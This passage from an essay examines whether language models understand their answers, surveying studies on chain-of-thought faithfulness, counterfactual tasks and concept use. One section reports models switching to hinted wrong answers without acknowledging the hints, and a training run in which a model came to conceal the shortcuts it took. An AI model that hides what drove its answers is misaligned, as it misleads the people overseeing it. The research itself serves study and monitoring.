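These accounts can disagree about the juror. He would still think the defendant innocent if a key witness withdrew her testimony, but he would change his mind if he found out that he had read the wrong star sign, which suggests that his belief is based on the horoscope. In the jury room, however, he would be too embarrassed to mention the horoscope and would talk about the testimony, so an account based only on what he said would wrongly treat the testimony as his reason.

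That kind of account doesn't help with language models either. A model can defend nearly anything it writes, and the defense may have had nothing to do with the answer. It is also hard to say whether anything *seems* to a model to be a good reason. The causal account and the one about giving up beliefs are more useful because they suggest an experiment in which researchers change or remove the supposed reason and see whether the answer changes.

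Someone can understand why a claim is true even if they first believed it for another reason. A student may accept a theorem on her lecturer's word, then come to understand why it is true by working through the proof months later. A model could likewise answer from memory and still understand why the answer is right. But if the reasons played no part in producing the answer, a correct answer is no evidence that the model understands them.

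### Right actions with wrong explanations

In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) argues that language models systematically lack proper basing relations between the reasons they give and their answers. The evidence comes from two experiments, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5. In each round, the model read measurements, wrote a hypothesis about what was holding performance back, chose a change from a list, and saw the result.

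In the first experiment, the model tried to make programs run faster by adjusting how a compiler translated them into processor instructions. Its changes helped 72% of the time, but the measurements matched its explanations only 41% of the time. For one program, it proposed handling several numbers in a single instruction so that the processor would use slower memory less often. The program ran at most about 1% faster, but the processor used slower memory as often as before, so the improvement must have come from something else.

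In the second experiment, the model adjusted the settings for training a small image-recognition network. This time its explanations matched the measurements 90% of the time, but its changes helped only 60% of the time. In one round, it correctly worked out that switching to another training method had made training unstable. It responded by capping the size of each adjustment to the network, but the error score rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

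Chacón Sartori concludes that the model's actions were not based on its explanations. In the first experiment, it succeeded even though its explanation of the cause was wrong. In the second, its correct diagnoses often did not lead to effective action.

The results show that success and a correct explanation don't always occur together, but not that the actions had some other basis. People once drained swamps because they thought bad air from them caused malaria. Draining helped because it removed the places where mosquitoes bred. The theory was false, but it was still their reason for draining the swamps. A doctor can also diagnose an infection correctly and, because of that diagnosis, prescribe a drug that fails. Capping the adjustments is a standard response to unstable training, so the model's failed remedy may well have followed from its diagnosis. To find out, someone would have to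 give the model a different diagnosis and see whether it chose a different remedy.

Chacón Sartori also acknowledges that two experiments can show only that such mismatches are possible, not how common they are. The scoring was also rough. An explanation counted as correct if the measurement it mentioned moved as predicted, which can happen by coincidence. When the models reasoned at greater length, the rate of mismatches fell from 50% to 20%, although their results did not improve. The experiments still support the narrower point that a model can do something that works and explain it sensibly without knowing why it worked, and this matters for any test of understanding.

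Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, goes further and claims that the knowledge a chatbot reports is never the basis for how it behaves. A chatbot can recite the rules of chess perfectly, then make an illegal move in the middle of a decent game. Broersen also imagines a model trained on chess books that get the rules wrong but print only legal games. The model would state the wrong rules but play legally, and nothing in its training would reveal the conflict. Broersen argues that what an ordinary model says about the rules matches how it plays only because the people who wrote its training text knew the rules and followed them.

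The strange books show that learning to predict text can produce a model whose play has nothing to do with the rules it states, but not that every model is like that. People can also act without regard to the rules they state. Many English speakers learned at school never to end a sentence with a preposition, yet they end sentences that way all day without noticing. Broersen's argument is also weaker when the model has just written the rules down. The rules are then part of the input from which it calculates its next move, and an experiment can determine whether they affect that move.

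### How a model knows that Fermat's Last Theorem is true

In 2024 the AI researcher Owain Evans described asking GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, whether Fermat's Last Theorem was false. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is a whole number greater than 2, and its proof runs to more than a hundred pages. GPT-3.5 answered "No" at once, and Evans was confident that it had not evaluated the proof first.

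Evans's account, which he presented as partly speculative, is that a quick answer like this comes mainly from what people have written. Pretraining exposes the model to a great many human answers, and later training gives more weight to the kinds of sources that tend to be accurate. The model then does something loosely like taking a weighted vote, so it isn't repeating any one person's answer and can be more accurate than most of the people it learned from.

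A calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose 101 sources each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if they all copied their answer from one encyclopedia, the majority would be no more reliable than the encyclopedia. Evans likewise says that models do badly when nearly all the human answers on a subject are poor.

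So the quick answer is based on something like testimony. If the user then asks why the theorem is true, the model may give a decent outline of the proof, but the outline comes too late to have caused the answer. Evans thought that reasoning was much more likely to be a cause of the answer if the model wrote it out first. He also allowed that some quick answers are exceptions, because a model can do a little reasoning internally before it writes its first word. It might do this if asked whether President Eisenhower was born before George Orwell, since few texts make that comparison.

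Evans compared the model with people. Many people can state Fermat's Last Theorem, but hardly any have read the proof. They trust mathematicians, which is a good way of knowing *that* the theorem is true. Evans thought models were in this position more often than people are, because they recall far more facts. Evans also thought models might be less aware than people of why they assert what they do.

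Since then, developers have released reasoning models, which they train to write a long chain of thought before answering. Many more answers now follow written reasoning, especially in mathematics and programming. Evans's description of quick answers still fits much of what models recall from memory, which is reasonable for established results like Fermat's theorem that a model doesn't need to prove again each time.

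The distinction between quick and reasoned answers has become less clear, though. As Evans noted, developers can take answers a model reached by slow reasoning and train a model to give them immediately. Such a model would be a bit like a mathematician who checked a proof years ago and now only remembers that it works. Its answer would look the same as one based on hearsay.

### Tracing answers back to training documents

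In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) took 5 million documents from the pretraining text of two models and estimated how much each document had contributed to a given answer.

The obvious method is to remove one document, train the model again, and compare. That would be hopelessly expensive, so they used an approximation. Suppose training has found the parameters that make the total penalty as small as possible, and we now give document x a little extra weight, ε. The best parameters then shift by roughly

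−ε H⁻¹ ∇L(x).

Here ∇L(x) shows how the penalty on document x changes as each parameter changes, and H describes how the total penalty curves around its lowest point. If f is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its answer, that shift changes f by roughly

−ε ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x).

The coefficient of ε is the document's *influence* on the answer. A high positive influence means that giving the document more weight in training would have made the answer more probable.

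The two models, from the company Cohere, had 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the world's tallest, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics, such as working out (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line through two points. For each question, Ruis and colleagues searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer.

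| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions whose answer was in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions whose answer was in the top 500 documents | 7.4% | 0% |

The collection did contain steps of the answers to 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, which a search of only part of it found in documents outside the top 500. The influential documents tended instead to show how to do the kind of problem being asked. For slopes, many of them gave the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁) in mathematical notation or as code. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with the others too, which was usually not the case for factual questions.

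This fits Evans's account of factual answers. The models seem to have learned about mountains from texts that state the answer, and about slopes from texts that demonstrate a method. This doesn't show whether they understood the method, since a child can also learn to "invert and multiply" from worked examples without understanding why it works.

Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that their results might have another explanation, since they examined only a sample of the training text and could have missed rare documents that mattered most for the reasoning questions. They think this is unlikely, partly because the documents they found were highly relevant. The pattern also mostly disappeared with control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning. The study left out the later stages of training and covered only easy mathematics. Because it measured influence on the whole response,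 including the written steps, it can't show whether the final answer depended on those steps.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers test that last point by adding something to a question that should not affect the answer. If the answer changes, they check whether the chain of thought mentions the addition. Turpin and colleagues used this method in 2023, before there were reasoning models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the cues Turpin's team added, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, swayed the models without appearing in their explanations. An online essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains that if a model writes much the same reasoning for two versions of a question but gives different answers, the reasoning can't be the whole cause of the answer.

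Another group that year cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. If an answer depends on the written steps, a mistake in them should often change the answer. Causal theories of basing suggest a similar experiment. According to Young, the results varied greatly from task to task, so a single model may depend on its written reasoning for some questions and hardly at all for others.

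In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, and looked at the cases in which the hint changed the model's choice. According to Young, Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 reasoning models from nine developers, using 498 questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and Young used another model to classify whether their reasoning acknowledged the hint.

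| What the hint told the model | Switched answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's data tags list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorized access to the answer key | 79.4% |

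The average rate was 69.7%. Individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently better.

The exact figures deserve little weight because they vary with the test and with how responses are judged. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly double its score in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledging a hint. A second way of judging the same responses raised the overall average from 69.7% to 82.6%.

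Some of the switches may also have had nothing to do with the hints. When Young added no text and only reordered the options so that the wrong answer came first, 186 answers switched to it. In the same number of attempts, only 650 answers switched after the hint about an earlier conversation. If something like 186 of those would have switched anyway, the hint didn't influence a fair part of the switched answers that failed to mention it.

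People who see only a model's final answer learn even less. Using a cruder keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only about 28.6% of final answers. GPT-OSS-120B referred to the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and none of its final answers.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) attributes part of the apparent unfaithfulness in tests with hints to incomplete explanations. A juror who was swayed by both the testimony and a horoscope, but mentioned only the testimony, would still be giving one of his real reasons. This defense works less well for Young's experiment, because the hinted answers were wrong and the models had not chosen them without the hint. If a model's chain of thought argues for such an answer and never mentions the hint, the model is probably making up a case for it.

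Training can make the problem worse. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts less often, but it failed to mention a larger share of the shortcuts it took.

### When a model needs its written reasoning

The hints in these experiments were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It gave three models mathematics problems that they could not solve on their own, along with clues to the answers. The answers were whole numbers and there were no options to choose from, so a model that got the answer right had almost certainly used the clue rather than guessed.

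Some clues took several steps to decode. In one, an email gives the answer to the mathematics problem as 4 more than the solution to a brainteaser. In the brainteaser, Henry the donkey bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and has 8 inches left. The pasta was therefore 11 inches long, and the answer to the mathematics problem is 15. METR first checked which clues a model could decode without writing out its reasoning.

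When a model needed to write out its reasoning to use the clue, it almost always showed what it was doing. METR found only three runs out of 21,272 in which a model plausibly left out major steps and did not mention the clue. Under a stricter standard, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with hard clues.

A chain of thought can give a false account of where a calculation came from and still show the calculation, so readers can check it. METR illustrates this with an invented example in which the model is given the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23.

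METR also gave another model the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and had it judge whether the first model had used one. It flagged 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. These figures come from artificial conditions, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended not to use the clues until METR wrote a prompt to make it do so. METR was concerned that the prompt might also have made the models mention the clues more than they otherwise would.

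METR suggests treating a chain of thought more as a scratchpad that the model uses than as a story about how it thinks. On that view, how far we should trust the written reasoning depends on whether the model needed it to reach the answer. If a model solves a problem that it could not solve without writing, the writing very probably helped produce the answer, but if it could have answered straight away, the written reasons may have made no difference. That is a risk even with a short sum. Researchers who traced how one model adds two numbers found that it used a different method from the one it described.

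Even when the written steps do produce the answer, the model may only have learned to carry them out, without grasping why they work.

### People misreport their reasons too

It would be unfair to hold models to a standard that people don't meet. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a study, presented to participants as a consumer survey, in which 52 passersby compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, nearly all of them denied it.

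In another study, students memorized pairs of words, including the pair "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across all the word pairs, memorizing them doubled the rate of related answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as the reason for their answers, instead saying things like "My mother uses Tide".

Nisbett and Wilson also discuss an older experiment by Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and most then solved the problem within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even under persistent questioning. Some people had first seen a useless hint, and all of them said that it had helped and that the real one had not.

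Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often don't observe what caused their choice, so they infer a plausible cause, much as an onlooker might. People's reports of their reasons are accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and go wrong when it is not. A language model has learned from many human explanations, so it should be very good at producing plausible reasons whether or not they affected its answer. Psychologists have similarly found that people may stick to a moral judgment after they run out of reasons for it.

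The human evidence also calls for caution. Nisbett and Wilson say they mostly picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies can't show how often people misreport their reasons in daily life. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study doesn't show introspection to be untrustworthy, because introspection is about the process of deciding, not the causes of that process. A shopper might correctly remember comparing the fabrics and thinking the last pair felt smoother, without knowing that the pair's position had affected how it seemed to her.

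The human studies are also a better match for a model explaining an answer it gave at once than for a chain of thought, because Nisbett and Wilson mostly asked people for their reasons after they had chosen. A chain of thought is more like the rough work a pupil does before answering, and a teacher can learn more from that work than from asking the pupil about it the next day.

Misreporting a reason doesn't prove a lack of understanding in either case. The shopper may know a great deal about stockings, and the people in Maier's experiment understood well enough why a weight on a cord would swing, but their explanations were poor evidence of what had led them to their answers. Nisbett and Wilson discovered the effect of position by accident, when they counted what people chose during a failed attempt to influence them with the smell of the clothes.

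## Do models only repeat familiar statements and procedures?

A model can write out every step of a calculation correctly and still have only memorized the steps. Researchers try to detect this by changing the problem. Suppose a child who has learned to carry at ten is asked to add 2 hours 45 minutes to 1 hour 30 minutes. If she knows why we carry at ten, she can work out that minutes carry at sixty and get 4 hours 15 minutes, but if she has only memorized the rule, she gets 3 hours 75 minutes.

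Similarly, a *counterfactual task* is a familiar task with one rule changed so that the memorized procedure gives the wrong answer. These tasks test the abilities on Hills's list that are hardest to fake.

One test can't establish whether a child understands carrying. A child who understands it can slip when tired, and one who doesn't may pass by using a separate rule learned for clocks. So researchers try many tasks and also look at the wrong answers. If the correct answer is 4 hours 15 minutes, a child who answers "3 hours 75 minutes" has added the minutes without converting 60 of them into an hour, while one who answers "4 hours 10 minutes" has probably slipped.

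### Rare ciphers and strange number systems

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a model that learns by predicting internet text should do better on tasks that are common in that text than on rarer versions that are no harder.

In one test, McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4, then the leading model, to decode shift ciphers, which replace every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "dog" becomes "eph", and with a shift of 2 it becomes "fqi". Anyone who understands how to decode a shift of 1 can decode a shift of 2. The researchers gave the model 100 ordinary sentences in each of the 25 possible shifts. They told it the shift every time and showed it an example.

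| Shift | Sentences GPT-4 decoded correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 76% |

GPT-4 also decoded at least half of the sentences with a shift of 13, but fewer than 3% with any shift other than 1, 3 and 13, which are the three most common in web text. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people on internet message boards use 13.

GPT-4 can hardly have memorized the answers, because the sentences came from news stories, which are rarely published in cipher. It used some kind of method, but one that worked only for shifts it had often seen. With rarer shifts, it sometimes wrote a fluent sentence that had little to do with the encoded text. For example, one message said that something was not exactly planned from the beginning, and GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

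GPT-4 also decoded ciphers less accurately when the answer was an unlikely string of words, even though decoding letter by letter is no harder in that case. On one cipher, it decoded 51% of messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was a jumble such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

GPT-4 also did better on familiar versions of arithmetic and spelling tasks. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. It correctly formed a word from the first letters of a list of words 76% of the time, but only 3% of the time when it had to use the second letters.

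In 2024 the same researchers retested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as the second-letter task. But it still did better when the task or the answer was common.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks. In one, models had to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and a carried 1 is worth nine instead of ten. Take 46 + 35:

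- 6 + 5 is eleven, which is one nine and two left over. Write 2 and carry 1.
- 4 + 3 + 1 is eight. Write 8.

In base 9, 46 + 35 is 82. We can check this by converting to base 10. The base-9 number 46 means 4 × 9 + 6 = 42, and 35 means 3 × 9 + 5 = 32. They add up to 74, which is 8 × 9 + 2. A model that adds as if the numbers were in base 10 will answer 81.

Other tasks used a version of the programming language Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, a guitar with a retuned string, and a chess game in which the knights and bishops swap starting positions. A model might fail such a task just because it missed the instruction, so Wu and colleagues also asked an easier question about each changed rule. In base 9, for example, they asked which number comes after a given one, such as 20 after 18.

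Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on altered versions of familiar tasks, such as arithmetic in base 9. The models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than on the familiar versions. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on narrow procedures that did not carry over to the altered tasks. That seems right, although a drop in scores does not prove rote learning. Most adults would also be slower and make more mistakes in base 9, even though many of them understand carrying.

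Later tests made smaller changes. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues published GSM-Symbolic, a set of school word problems in which they could swap names and numbers without changing the method of solution. Models' scores fell when only the numbers changed. They fell further when the researchers added a sentence that had no bearing on the answer. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five, although a small kiwi is still a kiwi. (Researchers have since added irrelevant details to moral cases too.)

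Subtracting the five is a mistake, but it fits the rule "use every number", which many children have discovered. The rule usually works because school problems rarely include a number that the pupil doesn't need.

*Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) adapts the same kind of problem to AI agents that store solved examples and consult them later. In one stored example, Leo has 23 minutes to get to school, walks for 3 minutes and rides a bus for 8, so he has 12 minutes left. The new question is how long such a trip takes. The answer is the sum of the two parts, but an agent that copies the stored procedure will go on to subtract.

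### Defining a concept and failing to use it

If a student can say that a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables, most teachers will assume that she can also recognize one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked whether we can assume the same of a language model. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

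"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" argues that exams can test whether people understand a concept because people misunderstand it in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will define the form incorrectly and write haikus with the wrong syllable count, so one good question exposes the mistake.

The formal version goes like this. An *interpretation* of a concept is a function f that gives 1 to every string of text it counts as valid, such as a definition or an example, and 0 to the rest. Let f\* be the correct interpretation, H the set of interpretations that people actually have, and M the set that models might have. A set of questions S is a *keystone* if it is just big enough that, for every f in H,

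if f = f\* on all of S, then f = f\* everywhere.

Suppose that anyone who misunderstands a concept would get at least one question on an exam wrong. Then a person who answers every question correctly must understand the concept. The exam also works for models if the ways they can interpret the concept are the same as the ways people can. But if a model can have an interpretation that gives the right answer to every exam question and a wrong answer elsewhere, it could pass the exam and still misunderstand the concept.

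Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams made for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand things in the ways people do. This is slightly too strong, because an exam would also work if models had misunderstandings that people don't have, as long as each one led to at least one wrong answer on the exam. But nobody can assume that without checking, and their experiments try to check it.

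The study tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, such as the haiku and the slant rhyme. Nine came from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. Eleven were psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something because of what you have already spent on it. Each model defined every concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct.

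The models then had to use the concepts they had correctly defined. They classified examples ("Is this a slant rhyme?"), generated new examples under constraints, and edited examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly and then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

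| Task, after a correct definition | Published "potemkin rate" | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% |

The first row differs because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for classification. Guesses on yes-or-no questions are wrong half the time, so doubling gives pure guessing a score of 1. This is a reasonable way to compare a model with chance. A score of 0.55 means the models got nearly three quarters of the questions right, though readers will probably think it means they got more than half wrong.

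Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models' answers were consistent. Nine models wrote five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, each model then classified what it had written as an example or a non-example. The classification conflicted with the model's first answer about 11% of the time (published as 0.22, again after doubling). The researchers take this as evidence that the models' ideas of the concepts were conflicting, not just wrong.

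That conclusion fits some models much better than others. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, but the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so in only about 2%. Despite this consistency, DeepSeek-R1 still got about half of its edits wrong.

In another, automatic test, a model that had answered an exam question correctly wrote five more questions on the same concept and answered them. It also wrote a subtly wrong version of each answer, then graded all the answers. About 31% of the time, the grade didn't match whether the model had meant the answer to be right or wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call their figure a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the test misses cases where a model unintentionally gives a wrong answer and then grades it as correct. But some of the errors they count may not be misunderstandings. A person who fully understands percentages can overlook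 a wrong digit in a calculation, especially if someone tried to make it hard to spot.

The most serious weakness of the study is that no people took the tests. Mancoridis and colleagues looked at the models' failures and judged that a person who understood the concept would not make them. That judgment is hard to dispute for the rhyme. But their argument depends on people who can define a concept nearly always being able to use it, and teachers have long known that many, like Alice with her chemistry textbook, can only repeat what they have read.

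Some of the tasks were also harder than they sound. For the biases, models had to say whether the writer of a Reddit post showed, for example, "naive cynicism", and the correct answer was the one most of three psychologists had chosen. DeepSeek-R1 got about 41% of those questions wrong but only 9% of the classification questions in game theory, where answers can be calculated. In the generation task, a model might have to write a paradox about friendship that uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity", so it could get the paradox right but fail on the dialogue. Each model also generated only one example per concept. Two models failed all nine in game theory, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes with the biases.

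One could also object that a single definition is too short a test. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated this objection by also requiring some correct classifications, but models that met this requirement were only a little more likely to answer all ten further questions correctly. That is a high bar, though, because a model that gets each question right 95% of the time, independently of the others, will get all ten right only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time.

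More recent work suggests that the missing human comparison matters. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes everyday problems about cause and effect in which changing one word changes the right answer, such as whether soup will get hotter or colder. People and models often failed in similar ways. Both could be highly accurate on one problem and do badly on another that seems to need the same world knowledge. People who got a question wrong once were much more likely to get it wrong the second time, so their errors were not just carelessness.

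The Potemkin study is good evidence that a correct definition from a model of that period was a poor indicator of whether the model could use the concept. It is much weaker evidence that models misunderstand things in ways no person would.

### Agreeing with a rule and then breaking it

In medicine, a model that can state a rule but not apply it could hurt someone. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) tested six models, including three reasoning models (o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model read short descriptions of patients or clinical trials and had to say whether a statement followed from the description, contradicted it, or did neither. In separate questions, the model had to say whether the medical rule behind each case was true.

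One description was of a 68-year-old woman with diabetes and severe kidney disease who takes a high dose of metformin. When asked directly, the models agreed that this dose is unsafe for her, because failing kidneys greatly raise the risk of lactic acidosis, a rare and potentially fatal complication. In the main task, the statement was that the treatment should control her blood sugar, reduce her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys. In one response, a model rejected the statement because of the danger. In another, a model called the relationship neutral because metformin isn't known for protecting kidneys, and didn't mention that the dose could be fatal.

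On average, the models answered 92% of the questions about rules correctly and 25% of the cases. On cases like the metformin one, where the answer depends on the combination of the drug, the dose and the patient's condition, they got 4% right. Asking a model to write out its reasoning helped somewhat with questions about whether a treatment had worked, but hardly at all with the others.

We should expect part of this gap even in people. The questions about rules state which consideration matters, so the model only has to judge whether it is correct, while the cases require the model to identify the consideration itself. In Hills's terms, answering the questions about rules is like following someone else's explanation and working through the cases is like finding the reason, and a medical student could be much better at the first.

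The size of the gap is harder to trust, because some of the official answers are doubtful. In one trial, 8 of 20 wounds healed within 14 days of treatment with silver sulfadiazine, and the statement to be judged is that the drug speeds up healing. The trial had no comparison group, so the statement neither follows from the description nor contradicts it. In their discussion, Jullien and colleagues treat "neutral" as the correct answer, but the answer in their template for this kind of question is "contradiction". The metformin statement is also debatable, because the drug could lower the woman's blood sugar while endangering her life.

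On questions about which risks were most serious, o3, one of the strongest models, got 0%, while Llama 3.2, a far weaker model with 3 billion parameters, got about a quarter right. This is odd enough that the answer key is worth rechecking. There were also only ten cases of each kind.

Models came to different conclusions when given the wound trial more than once. One response said that without a comparison group we can't tell whether the drug speeds up healing, and another said that healing in 40% of wounds supports the claim that it does. These responses can't both be right, whatever the answer key says. Yet when Jullien and colleagues asked directly whether the missing comparison group mattered, nearly every response said that it did. So these models could recognize the rule when asked about it, but sometimes didn't apply it unprompted.

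### Getting easy questions right every time

Much stronger models have appeared since then. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues), published in November 2026 by researchers at Google, tests whether current models can answer easy questions reliably. It has 136 questions and three close variants of each, which change things like the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of a picture. Some questions involve counting objects or reading an arrow in an image. Others are text puzzles about sorting a list, applying an arbitrary rule to symbols, or an event that never happened.

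They put each version to 18 models six times and estimated how often a model would get all four versions right four times each, which means 16 correct answers in a row. If a model answers one version correctly c times out of 6, the chance that four attempts picked from those six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The score for the question is this number multiplied across its four versions. It is a severe standard. A model that is right 5 times out of 6 on one version gets C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5/15, so a single mistake cuts its score for the whole question to a third.

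| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct all 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. Each got at least one version of every question right, so they were almost never completely unable to do a task.

Any model that makes occasional mistakes will score lower when all 16 tries must be right than on a single try, so the gap alone is weak evidence about understanding. The pattern of mistakes is more informative. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 right only about 0.978¹⁶ ≈ 70% of the time. It scored 92.4%, so its mistakes must be concentrated on a few versions that it gets wrong repeatedly.

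Kelly and colleagues found that when one of the better models failed a question, it usually failed only one of the four versions and got the other three right on every attempt. Different models also tended to fail the same version. On one spatial reasoning question, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. Models gave 78 wrong answers to that version and 11 to the other three combined.

This looks like partial mastery. Someone with no idea how to do the task would fail all four versions, while a person who has just solved three versions of an easy puzzle should be able to solve the fourth. The cause of the failure will depend on the question. Often the models may have misread the picture, since about 73% of all the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects that partly hide each other. A model that counts seven keys on a ring instead of eight may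 still understand counting.

About 8% of the wrong answers are more relevant here, because in these the model answered the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise. For example, it gave the textbook answer to a famous riddle after the researchers had changed the condition that the answer depends on. This is the same kind of mistake as answering 81 in base 9. We can't tell from the 8% how often models make this mistake, because most of the questions don't have a familiar version. The figure is also approximate, because another model sorted the mistakes into types and people only spot-checked the results.

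People also made mistakes on these questions. Each of the 136 original questions went to four people, who had no calculators or other aids, and 90.8% of their answers were right. That figure is inflated because Kelly and colleagues had removed every question that fewer than three of the four people answered correctly. On a question about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty. Nobody tested people on the variants or asked them the same question repeatedly. If a person's mistakes fell at random, someone who is right 90.8% of the time would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. So the strict scores do not show that the best models are less reliable than people.

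People did worst on logic and mathematics and best on pictures, while models showed the opposite pattern. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so their test is better evidence of models' weak spots than of how they do on ordinary questions.

### Which failures have gone and which remain

The best models have largely stopped making the errors that McCoy and colleagues and Wu and colleagues found in 2023, provided that they reason before they answer. The questions in *Humanity's First Exam* closest to those studies' tasks are the ones on mathematics and on following rules for symbols. On these, GPT-6.2 Astra met the 16-in-a-row standard 98.3% of the time, and Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon did so 97.5% of the time. A model with procedures as narrow as those of GPT-4, which could decode a shift of 1 but not a shift of 2, would have little chance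 of getting four variants right four times each.

Some of the old failures come back when the models reason less. When Kelly and colleagues turned Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning down from high to low, its score on those questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. Its score on questions about pictures fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. The effect also varies by model. GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the whole test fell from 92.4% to 74.3%, but Gemini 4 Neon's hardly changed.

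The effect of reasoning fits METR's finding that models needed their written steps to reach the answer when the clues were hard. It also suggests that the change after 2023 came from models writing out their reasoning before answering. A model that answers at once relies on what it has learned to do in one go, which works best for things it has seen often. If it can write out a changed rule and apply it one step at a time, much as a person does when first adding in base 9, it only needs to get each small step right, and most of those are familiar.

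Smaller models still make mistakes in simple procedures with text. Kelly and colleagues counted 132 such mistakes across the 18 models, counting one for each model that failed a given version of a question. The smallest, fastest models made 111 of them. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the right result step by step and then gave a different final answer. Those 42 mistakes probably didn't come from a misunderstanding, but anyone who saw only the final answer would have assumed they did.

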